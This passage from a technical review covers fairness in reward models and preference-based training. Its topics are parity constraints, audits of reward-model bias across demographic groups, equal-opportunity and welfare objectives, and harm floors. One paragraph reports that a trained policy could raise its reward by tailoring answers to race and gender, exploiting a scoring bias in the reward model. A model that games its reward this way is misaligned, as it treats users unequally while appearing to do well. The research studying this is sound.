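The theorem fails even if FARO must also fit people's preferences, which could keep it from choosing a constant reward. Suppose every prompt has one neutral answer and one stereotyped answer. The reference model gives the stereotyped answer to 10% of prompts about group A and 40% of prompts about group B. People prefer the neutral answer in 70% of comparisons about A and 90% of comparisons about B. The two groups have equal amounts of data, and $\beta=1$.

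| Reward | Average $q$, A | Average $q$, B | Stereotyped answers, A | Stereotyped answers, B | Policy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.58 | 0.82 | 4.5% | 6.9% | 2.4 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| Best fit with exact parity | 0.62 | 0.62 | 2.8% | 26.8% | 24 |

The last row shows the reward that FARO's parity constraint targets at zero tolerance. It equalises the averages by being slightly more confident about group A and much less confident about group B. This shrinks the neutral answer's lead for B, so the reference model's tendency to stereotype B remains after training. The policy gap is about ten times as large as with the unconstrained reward.

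If the reference model instead stereotyped A 40% of the time and B 10%, the parity constraint would help, narrowing the policy gap from 21 points to 9. The constraint's effect depends on the reference model, which it does not include.

Choi and colleagues' second guarantee is that fine-tuning can increase a policy's unfairness by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the policy's divergence from the reference model. But a gap between two rates cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information once the divergence reaches 0.5. Picking the best of ten answers can already produce a divergence of about 1.4.

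### What happens during reinforcement learning

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, ran the reinforcement learning that the FARO benchmarks left out. They first fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 prompts that did not mention demographics, then trained it for 1,000 steps against Skywork, a widely used reward model. The prompts in this second stage came in pairs that differed only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male). They included only pairs for which the difference should not affect the answer.

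Training on helpfulness alone increased both reward and bias. The trained model showed the largest gap in yes-or-no decisions about people with different demographics. Three language models acting as judges also rated its written answers worst on all four criteria: consistent substance, equal assumptions about ability, neutral tone, and no irrelevant remarks about identity.

Skywork itself contributed to the problem. It scored identical responses about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black one, or a man instead of a woman. This gap is harmless in this kind of training, which compares responses only within a prompt. But responses also scored higher with the prompt they were written for than with its counterpart, by 0.09 points when the two prompts differed in race and 0.15 when they differed in gender. The policy could therefore raise its reward by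 tailoring its answers to race and gender.

Demir and colleagues tested four remedies. One adjusts the reward until the average scores for the two prompts match, partly by lowering the higher average. If answers to men score 8 and answers to women score 6, lowering the men's score to 6 satisfies the matching term as fully as raising the women's to 8, although the ordinary reward still favours higher scores for both. The most successful remedy swaps the demographic words in each answer and compares both sets of answers under the same prompt. All four slowed the growth of bias while keeping most of the gain in helpfulness, but none returned the model to its starting level. A remedy that matched the model's next-word probabilities did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse in written answers, so a test like BBQ can miss failures that users would meet.

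Accurate reward models can also lead to unequal results because some rewards are harder to optimise than others. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave each simulated user a separate reward model for how a robot should move, such as a preferred speed. Ordinary training served some users much worse than others, and an audit of the reward models' accuracy would not have identified the badly served users. Kim and Choi then tried training the robot for users whose rewards were easier to optimise and using the resulting policies as starting points for the rest. In one setting with 12 users, this raised average satisfaction from 0.34 to 0.51. Across their experiments, much of the improvement went to users whom ordinary training had served badly.

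Image generators have a similar problem. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) finds that race and gender predict the scores that reward models give to images, and that optimising those scores changes the demographics of the people depicted.

### Audits of existing reward models

Researchers have audited reward models by comparing their rankings with people's choices, by comparing the opinions they favour with survey answers, and by comparing average scores between groups.

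In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used the first method. They calculated how often each of nine reward models agreed with the choices of each demographic group, using data from more than 1,500 PRISM participants. For each of nine attributes, they then subtracted the lowest group's agreement rate from the highest. Across the models, the difference ranged from 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points for religion, 2.7 to 8.1 for location and 0.8 to 5.6 for gender. Some of the contrast between attributes may be an artefact, because the gap between the highest and lowest estimates tends to grow with the number of groups and the noise in each estimate. Religion, for example, has ten categories in the study, some of them small.

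Li and colleagues also prompted a language model to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, and scored the answers with a reward model. Answers written as a non-binary person averaged −6.02, compared with −5.57 for a man and −5.47 for a woman. Answers written as a non-religious person scored higher than those written as a member of any religion. These scores partly reflect how the language model portrays each group, so they are weaker evidence than the agreement rates.

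*Reward Model Perspectives* compared seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 American groups. It converted each model's scores for 493 opinion questions into distributions over the possible answers, then compared these with each group's answers. The models differed greatly in how closely they matched the public overall, but they tended to match the same groups best (the average rank correlation between models was 0.67). Southerners and people with less formal education were among the best represented. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group did not reliably bring it closer to that group's views.

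*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared the average scores that eight reward models gave to research abstracts from eight academic fields, treating the fields as social groups. Each model scored 2,000 abstracts per field. For every model, the average scores differed significantly between the two fields in at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs. The largest gap between two fields ranged from 9.78% to 262.89% of the model's average score, depending on the model.

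These percentages are hard to interpret. Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the overall level of each prompt's scores, so a higher average for physics than for economics doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats physicists better. The percentage also depends on where zero falls on a model's scale. Average scores of 1 and 3 differ by 100% of their mean, but adding 98 points to both reduces the difference to 2%. The choice of measure also affects the conclusions. The two top-ranked models have the smallest percentages, so Song and colleagues conclude that the best models are also the fairest, but one of the two has the second-strongest statistical evidence of differences between fields.

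*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) converts existing tests of social bias into comparisons between answers. Leading reward models tended to score racial and religious stereotypes below the alternatives but gender and occupational stereotypes above them, and these opposite tendencies cancelled out in the total score. A model's rank on standard benchmarks did not predict its gender or occupational bias. The models that penalized stereotypes most strongly sometimes scored an irrelevant answer above a coherent stereotypical one. Auditors should therefore report each category separately and check that avoiding bias has not made the model less useful.

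### Matching scores or separating groups

Li and colleagues propose a repair called Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). It takes pairs of answers written for different groups that an existing reward model scores unequally, and fine-tunes the model to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))^2\big]+\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

The first term reduces the gap between the two scores, and the second keeps the parameters $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta_0$. Li and colleagues point out that a constant reward is optimal when $\lambda=0$.

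| | Gemma-2B, before | Gemma-2B, after | LLaMA-3.2-3B, before | LLaMA-3.2-3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in agreement | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Mean squared score difference | 0.534 | 0.078 | 2.671 | 0.447 |
| Chat benchmark | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Difficult chat benchmark | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety benchmark | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning benchmark | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

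The gap in agreement is the more meaningful measure of fairness here, because the score difference would fall by about as much if the model multiplied every score by 0.4, which changes no rankings. But the agreement gap can also close through levelling down, where agreement falls for the better-served groups. For example, a reward model that chose at random would agree with every group half the time. Li and colleagues report that agreement improved for previously neglected groups and fell slightly for some well-served ones. They tried several values of $\lambda$ and reported the model that did best on the test data, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

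Forcing the scores together is also a mistake when groups have good reasons to disagree. If one group wants short answers and another wants long ones, a reward model that scores both kinds of answer equally serves neither group. Gopinadh and colleagues instead train a separate reward model for each cluster of preferences. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, and collected 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. Their method clustered the raters by the answers they chose, without seeing the true groups, and fitted a logistic-regression reward model to each cluster.

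Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%. The pooled model was worse than guessing for two of the groups, whose accuracies rose from 40.3% to 73.1% and from 41.2% to 68.8%. The group that the pooled model had served best improved less, from 56.2% to 63.5%, and became the worst served. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups narrowed from 15.9 to 9.6 points, without lowering accuracy for any group.

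The experiment is a small demonstration that uses simulated preferences and does not train a policy. Gopinadh and colleagues call the group that did best under the pooled model the majority, but all three groups had the same number of raters, so the result does not isolate the effect of being outnumbered. Separate reward models also do not settle how to balance the groups' interests. If a tutor must use one style for a whole class, the developer still needs a rule for combining the groups' rewards.

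### Auditing outcomes for equal opportunity

An audit for equal opportunity has to measure what the trained system does for people of each type. For the tutor, the auditor would randomly assign students of each type to the trained model or the reference model and record every student's exam results. The reward model's predictions can't replace those results, because an error that distorted training would also distort the audit.

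The auditor then sorts each type's results and plots outcome against effort rank, with one curve for each type under each system. The table shows possible results from an audit of three hypothetical tutors, in exam points gained. Each type has a lower and a higher rank.

| System | Type 1, lower and higher rank | Type 2, lower and higher rank | Gap between type returns | Minimum of type means | Mean of rank minima |
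|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 6, 10 | 2, 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tutor F | 3, 5 | 2, 6 | 0 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Tutor G | 7, 11 | 4, 8 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Tutor H | 7, 11 | 1, 11 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

An auditor who reported only the gap would recommend tutor F, which narrows it purely by levelling down. Type 1 loses 3 points at the lower rank and 5 at the higher, and type 2 gains nothing. Tutor G leaves a gap of 3 points but raises both types at both ranks. The auditor should report the worst-off type's level alongside the gap and compare every curve with the reference model's, because a narrower gap with no curve rising anywhere indicates levelling down.

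Tutors G and H have the same gap and the same score on both objectives, but H leaves the lower-ranked students of type 2 worse off than the reference model did. Roemer's objective permits this because it weights all ranks equally. People who give more weight to the lower ranks would object, and they can do so only if the auditor publishes the curves. (The curves compare positions, not individuals. A student near the bottom with one tutor might have been in the middle with another, and nobody can observe the same student's results with both.)

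The audit needs more students than simply estimating each type's average would. If results have a standard deviation of 15 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain at the usual 5% significance level requires about 880 students of each type per system, or about 3,500 for two types and two systems. The auditor should not reuse the data that selected the tutor, because the noise that made it look best would inflate its results again.

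Tests with invented users are cheaper, but a model may behave differently when the purpose of the test is obvious. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) asked 14 language models to divide $10,000 among claimants. When claims visibly differed only in race or gender, the median model split the money equally every time. When the claimants' situations also differed, which disguised the comparison, the median model did so in only 2% of cases for race and 28% for gender. Unequal shares may be justified when situations differ, so auditors have to average over many cases to find a demographic effect. The disguised cases revealed disparities that the obvious ones had missed. An audit of the tutor should likewise include ordinary requests in which students' types show only through their writing and circumstances.

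A good audit result can also become outdated, because outcomes depend on who uses the system. Suppose type 2 consists of urban students, who gain 6 points, and rural students, who gain 1. If 80% are urban, the type return is 5. If the tutor reaches more rural students until they make up half of the type, the return falls to 3.5, although neither the tutor nor the reward model has changed. The auditor should then consider whether to add region to the list of circumstances.

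A new base model requires a new audit even if the reward stays the same, because type weights that suit one reference model can favour the wrong type on another. In the earlier example, reusing the weights lowered the minimum of type means from 6 to 3.6. An audit of the reward model alone would have given the same result before and after the change.

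## Choosing between equal opportunity and a welfare-based reward

A developer who can measure outcomes, train on them and audit the result still has to decide whether equal opportunity is the right goal. A welfare-based reward is simpler. It can maximise the average outcome, the product of outcomes (Nash welfare) or the minimum outcome, and it needs no data about people's parents. Some economists also argue that any departure from welfarism will sometimes favour policies that leave everybody worse off.

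### Five objectives and five choices

These objectives often lead to the same policy, but the table shows a case in which each leads to a different one. The two types are the same size, and each has a lower and a higher rank. The geometric mean ranks policies in the same order as Nash welfare.

| Policy | Type 1, lower and higher rank | Type 2, lower and higher rank | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest outcome | Minimum of type means | Mean of rank minima |
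|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 6, 20 | 2, 8 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| II | 8, 12 | 4, 6 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| III | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| IV | 2, 14 | 7, 9 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 2 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| V | 4, 10 | 4, 10 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 4 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

A utilitarian would choose policy I, under which type 1 averages 13 and type 2 averages 5. Nash welfare favours policy II, which narrows the gap between the types but leaves type 2's average at 5. Multiplying the two types' average returns instead of the four outcomes would favour policy I, with a product of 65 compared with 64 for policy IV. Someone who cares only about the lowest outcome would choose policy III, which makes the types equal but raises type 2's average by only half a point because everyone ends up near 5.

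The equal-opportunity objectives do much more for the worst-off type, whose average is 8 under policy IV and 7 under policy V. Policy IV has the higher type returns, but it leaves the lower-ranked members of type 1 five points behind their counterparts in type 2, so Roemer's objective favours policy V.

### Two separate obstacles

The objectives also need different data, and they differ in whether a plain reward (a fixed score for a single response) can express them.

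| Objective | What must be comparable between people | Type labels needed | Plain reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | Gains | No | Yes |
| Average with a fixed extra weight on one type | Gains | Yes | Yes |
| Nash welfare | Nothing, but each scale needs a meaningful zero | No | Not in general |
| Lowest individual outcome | Levels | No | Not in general |
| Minimum of type means | Gains and levels | Yes | Not in general |
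| Mean of rank minima | Gains and levels | Yes | Not in general |

All four combinations of the last two columns occur, because non-linearity and non-welfarism are different obstacles. If we replace the two types in the teaching-styles example with two students, the lower of their expected gains is 2 under either style and 6 under a coin toss. This objective is welfarist because it depends only on the students' own outcomes, but no score for single lessons can express it.

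A fixed extra weight on one type has the opposite properties. The objective is not anonymous, because if type A's outcomes count double, society Y scores 20 but would score 40 if the two types traded places. The objective is still a weighted sum, so a plain reward expresses it exactly.

Each obstacle needs its own remedy. Adding type labels to a reward model's input leaves the objective linear, and scoring the whole policy does not supply the labels if they are missing. For example, a generalised Gini function applied to individuals would still give societies X and Y the same score.

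Some fairness rankings avoid measuring utility. In his review of Fleurbaey and Maniquet's 2011 book *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, Matthew Adler places the book in a literature on fair allocation whose criteria do not presuppose utility numbers. A developer could use such criteria to divide money or teaching hours, but would need to know how each person ranks the possible bundles.

### The Pareto argument

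The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one policy to another, it is the better policy. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) argue that only welfarist methods can always respect it. Their argument does not need the cases on which Blackorby and colleagues relied, in which the same person has different parents under different policies. It works within a single society:

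1. Suppose a method is not welfarist. Then there are two situations, $x$ and $y$, in which each person is equally well off, but the method scores $x$ higher.
2. Start from $y$ and give everyone a little more of some good that they all want. Everyone now prefers this improved situation to $x$.
3. If the method's score changes continuously with the amount of the good, a small enough gift will not close the gap in scores.
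4. The method therefore still ranks $x$ higher, although everyone prefers the improved version of $y$.

One of their examples is the principle that the punishment should fit the crime. Suppose a method adds up the welfare of ten people and awards one extra point if punishments fit. If each person has 5 points of welfare under either of two legal systems, the system with fitting punishments scores 51 and the other scores 50. Giving everyone an extra 0.05 points under the second system raises its score only to 50.5, so the method still favours the first system even though all ten people prefer the second.

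The argument doesn't apply if fairness is used only to break ties between policies with the same total welfare. Even a tiny difference in welfare would then override fairness, which violates the continuity assumption in step 3. But this would also make fairness irrelevant to almost every real decision.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) replied in a comment with the same title. They accept the result for a single society, in which each person's utility function is fixed. But social choice theorists usually define welfarism more strongly, as requiring the same ranking of welfare levels whatever utility functions people have. A method could use only welfare within each society but choose the formula for each society based on some non-welfare fact. Ruling that out requires further assumptions, including transitivity and independence.

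In their response of the same title, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree but call the point irrelevant to their aim, because the fairness principles they criticise use non-welfare information even within one society. They also find the further assumptions compelling.

### Testing the objectives

Roemer's objective can fall into the gap that Fleurbaey and colleagues identified. If types are fixed and the outcome is welfare, the objective depends only on who has which welfare level. Step 1 of the argument then fails, because if each person is as well off in one situation as in another, both situations have the same mean of rank minima. The type labels matter only in comparisons between societies that assign people to types differently. Kaplow and Shavell write that this kind of welfarism within each society would satisfy none of the principles critics usually offer against standard policy analysis,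 but this version of Roemer's principle is an exception.

The equal-opportunity objective never favours a policy that leaves everyone worse off. If the members of each type are ranked from lowest outcome to highest and every member loses, the outcome at each rank falls, even if people change places. The worst-off type's outcome therefore falls at every rank, and so does the average across ranks. The objective may not increase when only the better-off type gains, but a developer can fix that by adding a small weight on everyone's average outcome.

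This guarantee covers people's final outcomes but not their prospects. Suppose a safe policy gives everyone 5, while a risky policy gives everyone in type 2 an outcome of 5.5 and each member of type 1 an even chance of 0 or 11. The risky policy raises everyone's expected outcome to 5.5, so people who judge risks by expected outcome would all choose it in advance. But about half of type 1 will end up with 0, and the mean of rank minima falls from 5 to 2.75. A welfarist who maximised the lowest final outcome would also reject the risky policy, so the type labels are not the cause of the conflict. The minimum of type means rises from 5 to 5.5, so maximising it would lead to the policy everyone prefers in advance.

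The Pareto argument is more serious when the outcome is narrower than welfare, as Roemer and Trannoy recommend. Suppose a strict tutor raises every student's exam result by 8 points but requires ten hours of homework a week, while a lenient one raises results by 7 points and requires two hours. Every student might prefer the lenient tutor, but both Roemer's objective and the plain average of exam results would favour the strict one. The conflict arises because the outcome leaves out free time, so a developer could avoid it by including homework hours in the measure.

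There are reasons to accept some conflict with preferences. A health ministry is responsible for health and may have no authority to trade it against other things people want. Students may also underestimate what better results will be worth to them later, especially if their circumstances taught them to dislike school, as in Cohen's example. A developer who argues that students' preferences are mistaken should be able to explain why, since the same reasoning could justify any amount of homework.

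A rule that requires only equality between types does worse than Roemer's objective on the Pareto test, because it can reject a policy that benefits everyone. With fixed types, the rule also passes step 1, since it uses only welfare levels and type labels. An objective that depends only on people's welfare therefore satisfies the Pareto principle only if it also rises when everyone gains.

### Fairness constraints that help neither group

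Common fairness constraints can cause this problem in practice. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) studied support vector machines, which in their simplest form accept or reject people according to which side of a straight boundary they fall on. Their fairness constraint limited the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary. They measured a group's welfare by the share of its members the classifier accepted.

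Tightening the limit moves the boundary gradually, but a decision changes only when the boundary passes someone. Until then, a stricter limit worsens the classifier's fit to the data without changing anyone's outcome. When the boundary does pass someone, that person may go from accepted to rejected. One group is then worse off, the other is no better off, and the classifier still fits the data less well than before. Hu and Chen conclude that always preferring the classifier with the stricter limit violates the Pareto principle.

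They tested this on Adult, a standard dataset of census records, with men and women as the two groups. As the limit tightened, each group's acceptance rate rose at some points and fell at others. Some stricter classifiers left at least one party worse off than laxer ones did, and no party better off.

The comparison is between groups, so a few individuals may still gain when their group loses. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of welfare, since a loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it. The covariance limit only approximates a limit on the gap in acceptance rates, which may explain some of the erratic changes. Hu and Chen argue that the same problem affects many similar constraints.

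The danger is greatest when a system can change how many people benefit. A bank can narrow a gap in approval rates by approving fewer loans in every group, whereas a college that always fills 40 places cannot reduce admissions from both groups at once. Tutoring is more like lending, because a tutor can help everyone less.

*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) responds to such findings by proposing a constraint that equalises groups' welfare. This constraint focuses on what people receive instead of on the classifier's errors, but it can still be met by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Setting a minimum level of welfare for each group avoids this.

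Hu and Chen also infer, from a set of decisions, the welfare weights that would justify them. If a planner divides a good optimally between two people, and a little more of it would add 4 points to the first person's welfare and 1 point to the second's, the implied weights are 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. A developer could use such weights to check whose interests a fairness constraint favours. For yes-or-no decisions, though, many sets of weights can justify the same choices.

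### Maximising total welfare above a floor

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise that maximises total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. Their method describes a model by how its choices affect people rather than by its internal parameters.

In their framework, a model repeatedly chooses between two options. For each choice $z$, the vector $\alpha_z$ lists how the first option differs from the second on features that people care about. The vector $\theta_n$ records how much person $n$ cares about each feature, and the model's own vector, $\theta$, determines how often it picks the first option. The model's impact vector is

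$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z^{\top}\theta)-\tfrac12\right)\right].$$

The impact vector $\psi$ is the average change in each feature compared with choosing at random. Person $n$'s welfare, measured from the same baseline, is $U_n=\theta_n^{\top}\psi$. Welfare is therefore linear in the impact vector, though not in the model's parameters. The possible impact vectors form a convex set, so maximising total welfare, with or without floors, becomes a linear optimisation problem.

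Suppose a tutor has two styles. Style A raises results by 12 points for type 1 students and 2 points for type 2, while style B raises them by 2 and 10 points. If the features are the two types' gains, then $\alpha=(10,-8)$, the gains from A minus those from B. Choosing the style by coin toss gives the types average gains of 7 and 6 points. Using style A in 75% of classes instead has an impact of $0.25\times(10,-8)=(2.5,-2)$, so the average gains become 9.5 and 4 points.

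Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a floor can apply to a group as well as to a person. The table shows the best policy for several floors on the returns of both types.

| Floor for each type | Use of style A | Type 1 return | Type 2 return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 75% | 9.5 | 4 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 50% | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| 6.44 (the highest possible) | 44% | 6.44 | 6.44 | 12.89 |

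With no floor, the policy is the utilitarian one. With the highest possible floor, it maximises the minimum of type means. A developer can therefore adjust the floor to move between the two objectives and see how much the sum falls, which here is a quarter of a point for each extra point on the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each further increase in a floor reduces the sum by at least as much as the one before.

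They also prove that a floor acts as an extra weight on whoever would otherwise fall below it, like the Lagrange multipliers described earlier. Here, the floor raises type 2's weight from 1 to 1.25. The two styles then score the same, so the weighted reward alone would again not determine the right mixture. The developer can instead find the right impact vector first and then the model that produces it. A model that scores style A about 1.1 points above style B will use style A 75% of the time.

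The same framework can include other constraints, such as a public-spirit constraint, which allows people to be made worse off if society gains enough. At one setting, a person would accept a loss of 1 point if average welfare rose by at least 3.

#### Kidneys, food, chatbots and trolley problems

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the framework to people's choices in four areas:

- Respondents chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on five features such as years of waiting.
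- Nineteen people involved in a food-rescue programme chose between possible recipients of donations.
- Annotators chose between language-model responses. The analysis covered 2,387 of them.
- Participants in the Moral Machine project chose which of two groups of characters to save in trolley problems.

People in the kidney and food datasets mostly agreed about which features should count in an option's favour but disagreed about how much. In the other two datasets, people often disagreed about whether a feature should count for or against an option. The tests on all four datasets also included a rule that answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. In the worst case, this rule can lose almost all the achievable welfare, but it lost only part of it on these datasets.

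The results for floors come from the language-model data. Without floors, the model that maximised total welfare, ordinary preference learning and the random-person rule each left some annotators worse off than random choices would have. Floors removed any harm beyond the chosen limit but reduced average welfare, and stricter floors reduced it more. A small number of annotators accounted for most of this reduction.

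"Welfare" here means how well the model's choices match a person's stated preferences. In the kidney data, this is the welfare of the respondents who judged the cases, not of the patients who might receive a kidney. A floor on welfare would therefore protect respondents with unusual opinions but might do nothing for patients from disadvantaged backgrounds. To represent equal opportunity, the developer would have to replace the preference vectors with predictions of each type's outcomes.

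The method also inherits the problem of comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences. It infers strength from choices, so someone who answers consistently can appear to care more than someone who answers erratically. This affects total welfare, but not whether a person is above a floor of zero, since multiplying a person's welfare by ten doesn't change its sign. The framework also assumes that preferences are linear in the features. The proofs that people cannot gain by misreporting cover certain voting rules and the random-person rule, but not harm floors, which give extra weight to people who appear to be losing out.

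### The case against aggregating preferences

Some critics reject combining everyone's preferences into one objective. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that Harsanyi's theorem is a formal argument for adding up utilities, but questions the theorem's assumptions. People's preferences may be incomplete, because some options are too different to rank, and there may be no common scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss.

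Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that survey answers can measure several things. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted short stories. Their combined answers may measure how much they would enjoy it, but not whether the chatbot should do it. They suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most annotators do not recognise antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their pooled judgements will probably cause harm. The developer could instead ask the people most affected, or even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

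Preferences also adapt to what people think they can have, a point Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. This favours equal opportunity over a preference-based reward. If students whose parents left school early have learned not to want a university place, an adviser trained to satisfy their preferences will not suggest one. An objective that measures qualifications or later income would reflect the loss.

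Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards for its particular role, negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car, for example, would follow the rules of the road instead of calculating how to satisfy everyone's preferences. More demanding versions of this view require standards that nobody could reasonably reject. If actual agreement is impossible, developers could use standards that people would hypothetically accept. Groups could also run separate systems, as long as each system has little effect on outsiders.

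Several of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objections apply mainly to a single powerful AI system that optimises the preferences of all humanity. They argue that the planning problem would be intractable, that no realistic developer would have an incentive to build such a system, and that it would concentrate power dangerously. These concerns apply much less to a tutor or a health-budget adviser. They accept that a single reward can be adequate for narrow tasks, such as maths homework, in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

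However, a tutor that must choose between two types of student is doing more than helping with homework, and it still needs an objective. Negotiation is better understood as a way to choose that objective than as a substitute for it. The students' parents might agree on a floor for each type, or on Roemer's principle, but the developer would still have to turn that agreement into a number for each policy. Separate tutors would settle a dispute about teaching styles, but not one about how to divide a fixed number of teachers' hours.

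### Which objective suits which situation

Before choosing an objective, a developer should calculate each one for a few realistic policies. If the same policy scores best on all of them, the developer doesn't need to settle the philosophical dispute. Otherwise, the best choice depends on the situation.

| Situation | Objective |
|---|---|
| The system can give every type what suits it best, and nothing is scarce | Average outcome |
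| The same type is behind under every policy that could become available | Average outcome with a fixed extra weight on that type |
| Unchosen circumstances cause much of the inequality, and the data support only an average for each type | Minimum of type means |
| The same, but the developer has many individual outcomes and wants people with the same effort rank to do equally well | Mean of rank minima |
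| Type labels are unavailable or unreliable | A welfarist objective that gives extra weight to the worse off |
| Outcomes are on scales that cannot be compared but have a meaningful zero | Nash welfare |
| A very bad outcome would be disastrous for any individual | Lowest individual outcome |
| People disagree about how much total benefit to give up for the worst-off type | Average outcome with a floor for each type |
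| A law requires equal rates between groups | The required constraint, plus a floor for each group |

More than one row can apply. A tutoring company might have reliable exam results for a few types of student, while parents and schools disagree about what justice requires. A floor for each type is probably the best starting point. It avoids levelling down, because any policy that was better for every type than one meeting the floors would also meet them and have a higher average. It also lets the schools see how much each increase in protection would lower the average before they agree to it. The company could begin by setting each floor at what that type gains from the reference model, which guarantees that at least one policy meets the floors.
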